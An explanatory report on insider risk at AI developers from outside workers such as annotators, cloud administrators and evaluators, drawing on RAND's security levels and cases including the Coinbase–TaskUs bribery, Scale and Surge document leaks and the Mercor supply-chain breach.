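# Contractors, vendors, cloud staff and external testers as insider risk at AI developers

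## Who outside the payroll can reach an AI developer's sensitive assets?

AI developers, the companies that train large AI models, rely on many people they do not employ. Data annotators write and grade the examples from which a model learns. Administrators at cloud companies run the servers, and technicians repair them. Engineers at partner firms build the model into other products, and outside evaluators test it before release. Each of them has authorised access to some of the developer's confidential assets. Security specialists use the term "insider risk" for the harm that these workers, or the developer's own employees, might do deliberately or by mistake.

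### What counts as an insider

*Defining Insider Threats*, a page from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as anyone who has or once had authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources. Its examples include contractors, vendors, custodians and repair staff. *Understanding Insider Risk* (2022), from CERT, a computer security group at Carnegie Mellon University, similarly defines an insider as an "employee, contractor, or other business partner" with present or past access. Under both definitions, a contractor is still an insider after the project ends. That contractor is dangerous if nobody has closed their account.

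The definitions differ on intent. The Department of Homeland Security's *Combating the Insider Threat* (2014) also names contractors and business partners, but it reserves the term "insider threat" for people who intentionally misuse their access to do damage. The newer definitions from Carnegie Mellon and CISA include accidents, so they cover an annotator who pastes confidential instructions into a public forum to ask for advice. They fit the problem better, because a large portion of insider risk comes from people who mean no harm, according to RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study of how to protect AI models from theft.

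### What there is to take

An AI developer has five kinds of asset that outside workers may reach:

- Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Whoever copies them can run the model without the developer.
- Training code is the software that produces the weights, and it shows how the developer's research works. Former staff complained that anybody with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many projects, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*; OpenAI answered that it invests heavily in security.
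- Training data comes with annotation guidelines, the written instructions that tell annotators what a good answer looks like. A competitor could read from them what the developer wants its next model to do.
- Unreleased models are those that the developer has not yet offered to the public, including models limited to chosen partners, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.
- Customer data covers the prompts, documents and files that users send to a model.

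Weights get the most attention because a thief who copies them could run the model outside the developer's control. Most outsiders who work with a model have only query access, which lets them send prompts and read the answers while the model stays on the developer's machines. The developer can log their prompts, refuse some of them, slow the traffic and close the account, but can do none of this with a stolen copy. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and puts the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). These are 2024 figures for old models, but they illustrate how much money a thief saves by not having to train the model. The thief still needs computing power and the model's architecture (the layout of its layers), but may be able to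 infer the architecture from the weights.

RAND lists two attacks that require only query access: model extraction, which works out a model's weights from its answers, and distillation, which trains a second model to imitate the first. Both take a great many queries, which gives the developer a chance to notice, whereas someone copying a file can finish before anyone looks.

### The five groups

Who checks an outside worker and who can revoke their access usually depend on who pays them and who controls accounts and building entry. The details vary by contract.

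| Group | What they touch | Who employs them | Who checks them | Who can cut them off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data annotators | Training data, annotation guidelines, sometimes answers from unreleased models | A data vendor or its subcontractor, often as freelancers | The vendor, on terms the developer sets | The vendor on its own platform; the developer on its own tools |
| Cloud administrators | Servers and storage that hold weights and customer data, sometimes the keys | The cloud provider | The cloud provider | The cloud provider; the developer can withhold keys or move its data |
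| Hardware technicians | Servers, drives, cables | The data-centre operator, an equipment maker or a repair firm | Their employer and the site operator | The site operator, who controls the badges |
| Partners' engineers | Model interfaces; under some contracts code or weights | The partner company | The partner company | The developer on its own systems; the partner for copies it holds |
| External evaluators | Unreleased models, mostly through query access | A testing company, a non-profit or a government body | Their own organisation | The developer, by closing the account; the evaluator for records it keeps |

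Control over these outsiders varies. The developer can close an evaluator's account at once, but it cannot dismiss a cloud provider's administrator and may not know the name of a subcontractor's annotator. A partner that runs the model on its own premises is harder still to control, because the weights are already outside the developer's systems.

Other outsiders may also be able to reach these assets. RAND mentions code-hosting companies, consultants who configure servers, specialists who manage cloud spending and firms that handle security alerts. It also includes maintenance and cleaning staff, since anyone with access to the right room can plug in a device. At the London offices of the bank Sumitomo Mitsui, attackers posing as overnight janitors installed devices that record keystrokes.

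### Five ways access goes wrong

The simplest risk is that a worker steals an asset for money, for a new employer or out of a grievance. Some assets are easier to steal than others. RAND notes that the weights of a leading model take up terabytes, which makes copying them easier to detect, whereas an engineer can memorize an architecture.

Someone who wants an asset but cannot reach it can bribe or coerce a worker who has access. In RAND's account, the recruiter need not reveal who he is. He can offer a worker payment for trying out a demonstration product, or tell one who thinks AI is moving too fast that a small leak would slow it down. He can also ask for a minor favour, such as copying a file, and then threaten to report the worker for it. An outside worker with low pay and little attachment to the developer looks like a natural target, though RAND does not compare how vulnerable contractors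 and employees are to recruitment.

*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report of 24 November 2026 that state espionage now targets the biggest technology companies, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have hired from US intelligence agencies in response. Anthropic has made 33 counterintelligence hires so far in 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024, according to *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026). In a criminal case that autumn, prosecutors accused an engineer employed by OpenAI of planting a recording device that the company found in an executive conference room. The engineer pleaded not guilty, according to *Help wanted* in The Straits Times.

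Insider risk can start with carelessness, without an adversary. CISA divides carelessness into negligence and accidents. A negligent person knows a rule but ignores it, for example by holding a secure door open for a stranger. An accident is a mistake such as sending a confidential document to a mistyped address. The two can be hard to tell apart for outside workers, because a subcontractor's staff may never have seen the developer's rules.

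Someone else may also use an outside worker's login. Attackers based in China used a credential stolen from a subcontractor to break into the US Office of Personnel Management, which keeps background files on federal staff, and took tens of millions of security-clearance records. An AI developer would also find such an intruder hard to detect, because its systems would register a valid user doing permitted things.

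Finally, an attacker can breach a vendor and take whatever it holds without touching the developer's network, or use the vendor to reach the developer. According to a press account that RAND cites, the attackers in the Stuxnet operation against Iran's nuclear programme first hit five vendors, and set up several front companies to get one mechanic into the Natanz plant with an infected USB device.

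The strict definition of an insider act requires intentional misuse, so it covers only theft and knowing cooperation with a briber or blackmailer. A worker fooled by a false story is a borderline case, and carelessness counts only under wider definitions. Attacks through a stolen login or a breached vendor come from outside but use an insider's access. CISA classes some of these as "indirect" third-party threats, a category that covers flaws in systems that expose an organisation's resources.

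The distinction matters because a background check may stop a would-be thief from getting the job but does nothing about a stolen password. Tightly limiting what each account can reach reduces the damage in all five cases.

### What RAND's security levels ask about insiders

Discussions of AI security often use a scale from SL1 to SL5, which comes from a 2024 RAND study. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights. It sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and defined each security level by the class of attacker that a system at that level can probably stop. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, co-author Dan Lahav heads a company that tests models for AI developers, so the study is partly the work of a vendor.

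SL1 should stop amateurs, and SL2 should stop most professional attackers looking for an easy target. Neither level's threat model includes insiders. RAND says this explicitly for SL2 and calls insiders one of the biggest remaining risks at that level. An SL2 developer reviews its vendors' security, but the whole relevant development team may have access to sensitive assets.

SL3 is the first level that covers insiders, together with criminal hacking groups. Its main tool is a cap on the number of people with access:

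- at most 100 people may run arbitrary code on the weights through a channel that limits how much data comes out;
- at most 50 may work with the weights directly, on a network cut off from the outside;
- at most 20 may make copies.

RAND suggests that an approved researcher could have an output quota of one gigabyte a month. At that rate, one person would need about 83 years to copy out a one-terabyte model. RAND advises developers to assume that a thief could manage with a tenth of the file or less, since compressed copies still perform well. Copying out a tenth would take one person about eight years, but fifty people pooling their quotas would need only two months, so the limit is of little use unless few people have access.

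RAND's experts disagreed about caps on the number of people with access to model weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

SL3 also bars third-party services from accessing the weights and requires any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material to match the developer's own security. Its vetting rules refer to employees, requiring background checks for all of them and extensive screening every six months for those with access to weights or other sensitive systems. The vetting of an outside annotator or technician therefore depends on how strictly the developer enforces the supplier rule. SL3 permits storage with a cloud provider on machines that no other customer shares, which leaves open what the provider's administrators can reach.

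SL4, meant to stop most operations by leading state hacking groups, restricts access further. Third parties may never access the weights or the protected machines that hold them, and no one person or pair can physically enter without further approval. RAND also asks for confidential computing, hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory so that the machine's administrator cannot read it. It doubts that a standard cloud service could meet the SL4 storage rules. SL5, meant to defend against the top-priority operations of the most capable states, requires supervision for everyone who enters. RAND judged SL5 out of reach in 2024.

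These levels are benchmarks, and RAND says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. They cover only the theft of weights, so a developer could satisfy SL3 and still lose its annotation guidelines or its customers' files through a vendor.

Later publications add to the scale without replacing it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) turns the top level into requirements for AI data centres. Infosecurity Magazine reports that CISA has updated the insider threat guide on which RAND bases part of SL3, adding material on access control and visitor screening. The most important addition for outside workers is RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), which sets out five parallel levels for know-how, the methods and design choices that make a model better. Know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, so it cannot be protected by locking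 up a single file. Some of it can pass in a short conversation or a look at someone's screen, so a visiting engineer could learn it without an account that can access the weights.

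## How have outsourced staff been used to breach technology companies?

One of the clearest examples of criminals recruiting outside workers comes from cryptocurrency. In May 2025 Coinbase, the largest crypto exchange in the United States, disclosed that criminals had bribed overseas customer-support agents to copy customer records. *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach* (Weiss and Roberts, 2025) traced some of the agents to Indore, India, where they worked for TaskUs, a Texas company that had supplied Coinbase with support staff since 2017.

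Most of the detail about the scheme comes from customers who are suing TaskUs, which calls their allegations "entirely without merit". A federal judge in New York narrowed the claims in July 2026, according to Perera's *TaskUs Trims Claims From Coinbase Breach Suit* (2026), but that does not settle whether the customers' account is true.

### How the records left TaskUs

Support agents have to open customers' accounts to answer their questions. The agents allegedly copied names, addresses, account balances, Social Security numbers and partial bank details, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *TaskUs Employees Behind Coinbase Breach, US Court Filing Alleges*. Coinbase said the theft exposed no passwords or private keys (the secret codes that control cryptocurrency), so the thieves could not empty an account themselves. Instead they contacted customers posing as Coinbase staff, using the records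 to sound convincing, and some customers transferred their savings to them.

According to the customers' amended complaint, one agent in Indore agreed in September 2024 to sell records. She photographed her screen with her phone, up to 200 times on some days, and the buyers paid $200 a picture. She and an accomplice then recruited colleagues, and team leaders and operations managers also took part (Weiss, *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers*, 2025).

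TaskUs had a rule against phones at desks. According to Sephton's *8 Shocking Claims from Coinbase Data Breach Lawsuit*, the customers' lawyers allege that TaskUs hardly enforced its security policies and had not installed software to log whose records each agent opened. By their account, TaskUs discovered the scheme on 1 January 2025, when it caught the agent with a phone at her desk. The phone held data on more than 10,000 customers.

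Software that monitors for copied files would miss a photograph of a screen, because the photograph leaves no trace on the company's network. But the agent must open each record before photographing it, and a log would record her opening far more accounts than she had customers to help. If the allegation about logging is right, TaskUs lacked the control best suited to detecting this kind of theft.

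TaskUs and the customers disagree about how many people took part. TaskUs says it found two workers who stole data, and that a wider criminal campaign had recruited them and also hit Coinbase's other support vendors. The customers' lawyers allege that dozens or even hundreds of TaskUs employees took part. TaskUs confirmed that in January 2025 it laid off 226 people in Indore who worked on the Coinbase account. A former employee cited in the complaint says the company did this because it could not tell who was involved. The layoffs fit that explanation but do not prove it, since a company might also close a site as a precaution or because it had lost the work. TaskUs has also claimed, without giving details, that Coinbase's own employees were involved.

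### When it began, and who knew

Coinbase reported in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notifications* (2025) that the breach affected 69,461 people and was caused by "insider wrongdoing". The company said the breach occurred on 26 December 2024 and was discovered on 11 May 2025.

Both dates are open to question. The customers' lawyers put the start more than three months earlier, in September. One customer says that in October 2024 a caller posing as Coinbase staff already knew his recent transactions. This supports the earlier date, although the caller could have got the information elsewhere.

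The hackers emailed Coinbase on 11 May to say that they had its data. But according to Weiss and Roberts, a regulatory filing by Coinbase indicates that it had already found some theft of customer data less than a month before the January layoffs. TaskUs says that it reported the two workers to Coinbase immediately. Coinbase may have treated the early signs as isolated cases and recognised a single campaign only when the email arrived. About four months passed between TaskUs catching the agent and Coinbase telling the public, during which customers did not know to distrust a caller who had their details.

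The hackers demanded $20 million in Bitcoin to keep quiet. Coinbase refused and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to arrests and convictions. It estimated the total cost of the breach at $180 million to $400 million. It also promised to reimburse customers who had lost money to the callers, and ended its relationship with TaskUs. According to Milberg's *Class Action Complaint* (2025), filed for another group of customers, Coinbase said the hackers' email claimed they had internal documents about its customer-service and account-management systems as well as customer records.

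Nobody has definitively identified the people behind the bribery. A man who claimed to be one of the hackers told Weiss and Roberts that his team bribed the agents and collected the data, then passed it to other groups who specialised in deceiving customers. He said the groups split the proceeds. Two security researchers who had spoken to him found him credible. If he was telling the truth, people who recruit a support agent don't need to know how to exploit the data themselves, because they can find a partner who does.

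Coinbase has since confirmed a smaller case. In 2025, its security team detected that a single contractor had improperly opened the records of about 30 customers, according to TechRadar's *Coinbase reveals insider breach did take place, customer info compromised* (2026). The contractor lost the job, and Coinbase told the customers and its regulators. Coinbase has not explained how it detected the access. The difference between these 30 customers and the 69,461 in the larger case suggests how much early detection can limit a breach.

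### What a record cost and what it was worth

The reported bribes were large compared with wages, which explains why bribery worked. A source familiar with TaskUs wages told Weiss and Roberts that its workers in India earn $500 to $700 a month. The customers' lawyers put entry-level pay lower, at $4,000 to $6,000 a year. At either wage, an agent could earn a month's pay from two to four photographs at the reported price of $200 each. An agent who took 200 photographs in a day could in theory make $40,000.

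The lawyers also note that a comparable support worker in the United States earns about $43,000 a year, and at these prices that worker could make nearly that much in one day. Employers therefore could not outbid the criminals by raising wages, though commentators on the case often blame low pay. Higher wages might make a worker less desperate or more attached to the job, but a limit on how many records each agent can open would probably do more.

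The reported figures are hard to reconcile. If each photograph showed one customer, the buyers would have paid $2 million for the 10,000 customers on the agent's phone, at $200 per photograph. Yet the lawyers estimate that bribes to all TaskUs employees came to half a million dollars "or more". Some photographs may have shown several customers, or the buyers may not have paid for every picture. Half a million dollars spread over all 69,461 customers is about $7 each, so the real price per customer was probably between $7 and $200.

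Two criminal cases suggest how much money a thief can make from such a record. In September 2026 a New York state court sentenced a 23-year-old Brooklyn man to 12 years in prison for taking $16 million from about 100 Coinbase accounts, an average of about $160,000 each, while posing as a company representative, according to Eslinger's *$16M Coinbase Crypto Thief 'Lolimfeelingevil' Gets 12 Yrs* (2026). In December 2026 federal prosecutors charged another man over an alleged $6 million scheme against more than 50 Coinbase users, an average of at most $120,000 each, according to EconoTimes's *Justice Department Charges 21-Year-Old Over Alleged $6 Million Crypto-Asset Scheme* (2026). The method was the same, though these men may never have used TaskUs records.

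| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| A TaskUs agent's monthly wage, from one unnamed source | $500–700 |
| Alleged bribe for one photograph | $200 |
| Ransom demand, per affected customer | about $290 |
| Coinbase's estimated cost, per affected customer | about $2,600–5,800 |
| Average taken per account in the Brooklyn man's thefts | about $160,000 |

If each theft brought in $160,000, buyers who paid $200 a record would recover their bribes by deceiving one customer in 800. At $7 a record, they would need to deceive only about one in 23,000. This estimate overstates the thieves' returns because it leaves out the cost of making the calls and assumes that their victims are as rich as the Brooklyn man's victims. But even if the average victim lost only a tenth as much, one success in 80 would cover the $200 price.

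### A missed patch at the FBI

An outside worker can also let attackers in without taking a bribe. In a recent example from outside the technology industry, the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) removed a contractor on 5 October 2026 over a breach of its jobs site. The contractor had failed to install a security patch, a software update that fixes a known flaw, on a system that an outside company managed for the bureau. Two sources identified the company as Accenture and the software as Oracle's PeopleSoft, used for personnel records, according to a Reuters story in Cybernews, *Exclusive-Accenture contractor removed from FBI following damaging data breach, sources say*.

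ShinyHunters, a hacking group, said it had broken into the site in September through Oracle's PeopleSoft software. In June, Google had warned that hackers linked to the group were attacking organisations that used PeopleSoft, and Oracle had published fixes the same day. If the contractor missed one of those fixes, the site remained vulnerable for about three months after the warning. Reuters could not establish whether or when the site's operators had followed the June advice.

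The hackers accessed descriptions of named employees' counterintelligence work, the home addresses of staff who handle human sources, and medical and psychiatric records. The security of some of the bureau's most sensitive personal data therefore depended partly on a contractor responsible for routine maintenance of a recruitment site.

The reason the contractor did not install the patch is unclear. David Neeson of the security firm Barrier Networks told ITPro, in *Accenture contractor removed over blunder in lead up to FBI breach*, that installing it might have disrupted another critical system, or that the decision might not have been the contractor's to make. If so, removing one person would do little to prevent a repeat. A stricter background check would not have helped either, because nobody has accused the contractor of dishonesty. The FBI could have protected itself by checking that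 the patch was installed.

Outsourced staff can also destroy data deliberately. Prosecutors allege that a worker at Opexus, which hosts data for US agencies, deleted about 96 government databases within an hour of being fired, according to CyberScoop's *Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins*.

### How many breaches involve a third party

The most widely quoted statistic on vendor risk comes from the annual Data Breach Investigations Report by the telecoms company Verizon. In the 2026 edition, third parties were involved in 48% of confirmed breaches, according to Expert Insights' *Supply Chain Breaches Surge 60% To Hit Half Of All Incidents* (2026). The figure was 30% in the 2025 edition, double the 15% of the year before, according to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025).

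Verizon's 48% figure is the share of breaches in which another company played a part, including through a flaw in software that the victim bought. A break-in through unpatched PeopleSoft would count even if the victim's own staff had forgotten the patch. So would a breach through the bribed agents at TaskUs, or one in which a hacker stole a vendor's password. The figure therefore combines breaches involving dishonest or careless outside workers with breaches in which no outside worker did anything wrong, and does not measure how many breaches outside workers cause.

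Software flaws probably account for much of it. Verizon (2026) found that 31% of all breaches began with attackers exploiting a vulnerability, which overtook stolen credentials as the most common way in for the first time in the report's 19 years. Subtracting 31 from 48 does not give the share caused by people, because some breaches fall into both groups and some flaws are in software the victim wrote.

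The figure also doesn't measure how likely a given vendor is to cause a breach. It is a share of the breaches that happened, so it can rise because companies use more outside software or because other kinds of breach become rarer. The 2026 edition uses data from 2025, before the latest AI models made it easier to find and exploit software flaws.

### What carries over to AI developers

The Coinbase thieves wanted many small records that each fitted on a screen, but a model's weights are a file far too large to photograph from one. If a photograph captures 5,000 characters of text, or about five kilobytes, an agent taking 200 photographs a day would collect one megabyte daily and need more than 2,700 years to copy a one-terabyte model. Most support agents and annotators never see the weights anyway, so someone who wants to bribe a worker for them has to find a cloud administrator, a technician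 or an engineer. There are fewer of these workers, and they usually earn more.

Annotation guidelines are much easier to photograph than the customer records taken at TaskUs. A worker could copy a fifty-page document in a few minutes, and a competitor would need only one copy. The theft would also be harder to spot, because reading the guidelines in full is part of an annotator's job, while an agent who opens 200 customer accounts in a day stands out in a log. Answers from an unreleased model fall in between, since a few may reveal what the model can do but training an imitation takes a great many.

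Annotators are also the outside workers whose position is most like that of the Indore agents, since they too usually work for a vendor. Mercor, which supplies annotators to AI developers, has itself been breached. A phone ban is hard to enforce in an office, and nobody is there to enforce it when annotators work from home.

Criminals already knew how to make money from stolen Coinbase records, and could sell them to others who did. A stolen set of guidelines or description of an unreleased model has far fewer possible buyers, mostly rival developers and states. The risk of a lawsuit should deter some rivals, but states have less to fear from the courts and can afford to pay far more than $200. AI developers should therefore expect fewer bribery attempts than a crypto exchange, but from better-funded recruiters.

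The customer data that AI developers hold resembles what Coinbase lost. An outsourced support agent who can open users' accounts could sell the users' details to someone who then poses as the developer's staff. If the agent can also read users' conversations with a model and sells those too, the buyer may find business secrets or material for blackmail in them.

Workers who recruit colleagues, as allegedly happened in Indore, could pool the output quotas that RAND proposes. A developer would therefore need to monitor the total output leaving a vendor's team as well as each worker's share.

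The FBI case points to a danger in recruitment and personnel systems run by vendors, which a developer could overlook while concentrating on its models. These systems hold no model weights, but they may show who works on the models, where those people live and what health problems they have. A foreign intelligence service could use that information to choose whom to approach.

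## What do data annotators see, and how has it leaked?

AI developers buy annotation from vendors such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, which recruit the workers and deliver the finished data. Anthropic, for example, trained Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 partly on data from labelling services and paid contractors, according to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*. Confidential material from all three vendors has leaked since 2025. Scale and Surge left files open on the internet, and hackers stole data from Mercor. The reporting does not attribute any of these leaks to annotators.

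### From guideline to model

An annotation project starts with a guideline, which the developer usually writes, though the vendor may add its own documents. The vendor then recruits workers, checks their identity and gives them tasks on its own website or the developer's. In some tasks, workers write an ideal answer to a question, and in others they choose the better of two answers. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, a worker in India described comparing answers from two models for Outlier, Scale's platform for freelancers.

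The developer trains its model to imitate the workers' written answers. It usually uses their rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers a worker would prefer. The developer then adjusts the main model until its answers get high scores from the reward model. Because workers follow the guideline when they choose, its rules shape how the main model behaves.

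A rival who got hold of a guideline would still have to hire annotators and train a model, so a guideline is worth much less than stolen weights. But it could save the rival months of working out which instructions produce useful data.

Some annotators also see what users type. Four contract workers who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbots told Business Insider that they saw users' real names, phone numbers and email addresses (reported in Fortune, 2025). They said such details were more common on Meta's projects than on similar projects for other companies. Four people are a small sample, but the comparison suggests that a developer can remove many of these details before conversations reach a vendor.

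### Documents that anyone could open

In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale was running projects for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could read (Ticong, *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, 2025). Contractors called the system "incredibly janky". Business Insider reviewed thousands of pages across 85 documents, some marked "confidential".

Anyone with the link could also edit some of the files. An intruder could have changed an instruction, and annotators who followed it would have unknowingly carried the change into the training data. Business Insider did not report that this happened.

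Surge had a similar leak a month later. A spreadsheet listed which websites Surge's workers should use and which they should avoid while improving Anthropic's models. The list had more than 120 permitted sites, including Bloomberg and Harvard University, and barred sites such as The New York Times and Reddit, according to excerpts of Business Insider's report on infoDOCKET (2025). The file was in an open Google Drive folder until Business Insider pointed it out, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*. Separately, Inc. magazine uncovered Surge's safety guidelines, last updated in July 2024, which cover subjects such as medical advice and hate speech, according to Futurism.

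The files from Scale and Surge show how much a reader can learn from annotation documents:

| Exposed material | What a reader could learn |
|---|---|
| At least seven manuals for Google | That its chatbot Bard struggled with complex questions, and how annotators should address this |
| Audio clips and standards of expressiveness for Meta | How Meta wanted a speaking chatbot to sound |
| Descriptions of at least ten xAI projects | What xAI was working on, including "Project Xylophone", a set of 700 prompts for improving conversation |
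| Surge's project files for Anthropic | That the work aimed to make the model sound more human, avoid offensive statements and cite documents more accurately |

The Surge spreadsheet also publicly embarrassed Anthropic. The Mayo Clinic, Cornell University and the financial research firm Morningstar, all on the permitted list, told Business Insider that they had no agreement letting Anthropic train AI models on their data. Anthropic said that Surge had created the document without Anthropic's involvement and that it had been "unaware of its existence until today", according to beSpacific's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic’s AI*. Surge declined to comment on this. If Anthropic's account is right, it could not have protected the file. A developer can reduce this risk by requiring vendors to keep all project documents on a system the developer controls.

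Scale said it was investigating thoroughly and had disabled public sharing of documents from the systems it manages. If changing one setting was enough to end public access to the files, Scale could have done it much earlier.

The open files also listed thousands of Scale's contractors, with their personal email addresses and labels such as "cheating". Some files recorded pay disputes and named people Scale had "mistakenly banned". The files would be very useful to someone looking for workers to bribe, because they show who has a grievance and how to contact them.

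### When a rival buys the vendor

Weeks before Business Insider's report, Meta had paid $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in Scale. Google and Microsoft then began to back away from Scale, according to a Reuters report that Ticong cites, though neither company confirmed it. They had an obvious reason to leave, since a competitor now owned nearly half of the company that held their guidelines. OpenAI had already been winding down its work with Scale for months, so Meta's purchase cannot explain its decision. Scale said nothing had changed on its side.

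A vendor's own staff can also take secrets to a competitor. In September 2025 Scale sued Mercor and a former Scale executive who had joined Mercor the month before. Scale alleged that he had copied over 100 confidential files, some on its strategy for a major customer, and passed them to Mercor, according to Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025). If the allegation is true, this was deliberate theft by a manager with a view across projects, whereas an annotator would normally see only the documents for their assigned projects.

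### The Mercor breach

In March 2026 hackers stole data from Mercor, a vendor that recruits experts such as engineers, lawyers and doctors to train AI models. The attack came from outside the company, and Mercor's workers were among the victims.

The attack reached Mercor through two other pieces of software. A hacking group called TeamPCP first compromised Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws, and used it to get the login of someone who maintained LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI models. The group then used the login to publish two versions of LiteLLM that contained malware, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The malware searched each machine for passwords and access keys and sent them to the hackers. LiteLLM dates the releases to 24 March, according to TechInformed,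 while The Next Web reports 27 March.

The Next Web reports that the infected versions were available for only about 40 minutes, but LiteLLM has about 97 million downloads a month, or around 90,000 in an average 40 minutes. Many of those downloads would have been older, clean versions, but even a small fraction of 90,000 is a lot of machines. Mercor described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, 2026).

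Lapsus$, an extortion gang, then claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. Mercor did not answer Nolan's questions about the claim. Court filings and the hackers' statements describe 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of interview videos and identity documents.

These figures do not measure how much the hackers learned about AI developers, because video takes up most of the space. Thousands of pages of guidelines, stored as plain text, would fill only about ten megabytes. The gang's published samples are better evidence, because they appeared to include Slack messages and support tickets, where a vendor's staff might discuss clients' projects. The Next Web, drawing on Wired's reporting, said the breach may have revealed how several developers select data and instruct annotators. Outsiders who later got into Anthropic's unreleased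 Claude Mythos Preview reportedly used the leaked data.

After the breach, Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects going, and Anthropic had made no public comment by early April. In July, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reported that Mercor had lost Meta's business because of the breach, but still listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers.

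Mercor (2026) announced on 25 June that outside forensic experts had helped it complete its investigation, which confirmed that the attackers got in through LiteLLM. On the same day, Mercor told affected workers that the incident involved their personal information and offered them free credit monitoring (*Notice of Data Breach*, 2026). Mercor said the breach affected a "very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. One lawsuit puts the number of victims at more than 40,000, which could be consistent with Mercor's statement because 40,000 is less than 1% of five million.

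Mercor also said that the breach had little effect on customers' data, because many clients run their projects on their own platforms. Mercor has a commercial interest in saying so, and its clients are better placed to judge. The explanation is plausible, though, since a breach of Mercor's systems would not expose data that Mercor never stored.

The breach does not seem to have hurt Mercor's business for long. In November 2026 it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its value a year earlier, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026). NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* reports that its chief executive claimed annualised revenue of $3 billion and more than 100 customers. Mercor kept growing after losing a client as large as Meta, so developers that want better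 security from vendors will probably have to demand it in their contracts.

### The workers' lawsuits

Workers began suing Mercor within days of the breach becoming public. By 23 April 2026 they had filed at least seven class actions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). The suits allege that the breach exposed recordings of job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers. Another proposed class action also names LiteLLM and the compliance firm Delve as defendants, according to Bloomberg Law. Mercor says it complies with the law and strongly disputes the "speculative claims".

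Many of the workers may never get a hearing in court. Mercor's agreement with its workers contains an arbitration clause, according to ClaimsHero, a law firm that is looking for clients to bring such cases. Arbitration is private, so it may reveal less about Mercor's security than a public trial would.

### Accounts for sale

A vendor may not know who is doing the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes people trading annotators' accounts on Facebook and WhatsApp. Vendors such as Outlier pay according to local wages, and an account registered in Spain or the United States earns far more than one registered in India, so workers in poorer countries buy accounts registered in richer countries, or rent them and split the pay with the owner.

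AlgorithmWatch tested this market undercover. One reporter used the identity of a man living in Spain, and a contact with a Kenyan phone number offered to open an Outlier account in that name. The contact signed up through a residential proxy, which makes internet traffic appear to come from an ordinary home. Vendors recognise and block commercial VPN addresses, but a home IP address looks normal. The reporters stopped when Outlier asked for a photo ID.

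The test exposed a weakness in Outlier's checks, although it did not show that the account would have passed them. The ID would have been genuine and its owner willing, so a check that compares the document with the name on the account would not detect that someone else will do the work.

The reporters also paid $100 for an account that the seller never delivered, so some of the trade is fraud against would-be workers. When they advertised for people to work on an account for 40% of its earnings, they spoke to six people in Kenya. One said that the owner of a Canadian account gave him 50%. Another complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts, which suggests that the company detects at least some such accounts.

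Business Insider found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to annotation accounts, according to Briefly's *AI training is booming*. Some accounts were real and others fake. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after Business Insider alerted it. The main annotation companies ban the resale of accounts and say they have safeguards against it.

Someone who works on a rented account may never have signed a confidentiality agreement. The vendor cannot identify that person, and closing the account does not stop them from renting another. Accounts are also cheap enough that a competitor or a foreign intelligence service could buy dozens. The seller who cheated AlgorithmWatch first asked $70 for an account that he said paid $35 an hour, so a buyer would earn that back in two hours.

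AlgorithmWatch found people who wanted wages or quick money, and did not report anyone buying accounts to spy on a developer. It asked Outlier whether the trade in accounts could let malicious actors reach sensitive material. Outlier did not answer directly, but said that every worker must pass an identity check and that it watches for suspicious behaviour while people work.

### Limiting what one annotator can take

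The most useful control is probably a locked-down website or remote desktop, run by the developer, that blocks copying, downloading and printing. If Scale's and Surge's clients had kept the guidelines there and barred other copies, there would have been no open Google Docs to find. A worker can still photograph the screen, as agents allegedly did in the Coinbase case.

A developer can also split a project so that each annotator sees only the rules for one kind of task, which limits what a single worker can reveal. But annotators need enough of the guideline to judge answers consistently, and someone who controls 40 accounts could collect the rules for many kinds of task.

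Vendors often hide the client's name. Mercor's workers do not know whose AI they are training, according to Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*. Hiding the name makes a leaked document less useful to a buyer, but vendors can easily make mistakes. Scale tried to anonymize its files for Google but left Google's branding in some of them. A model's answers may also reveal its maker.

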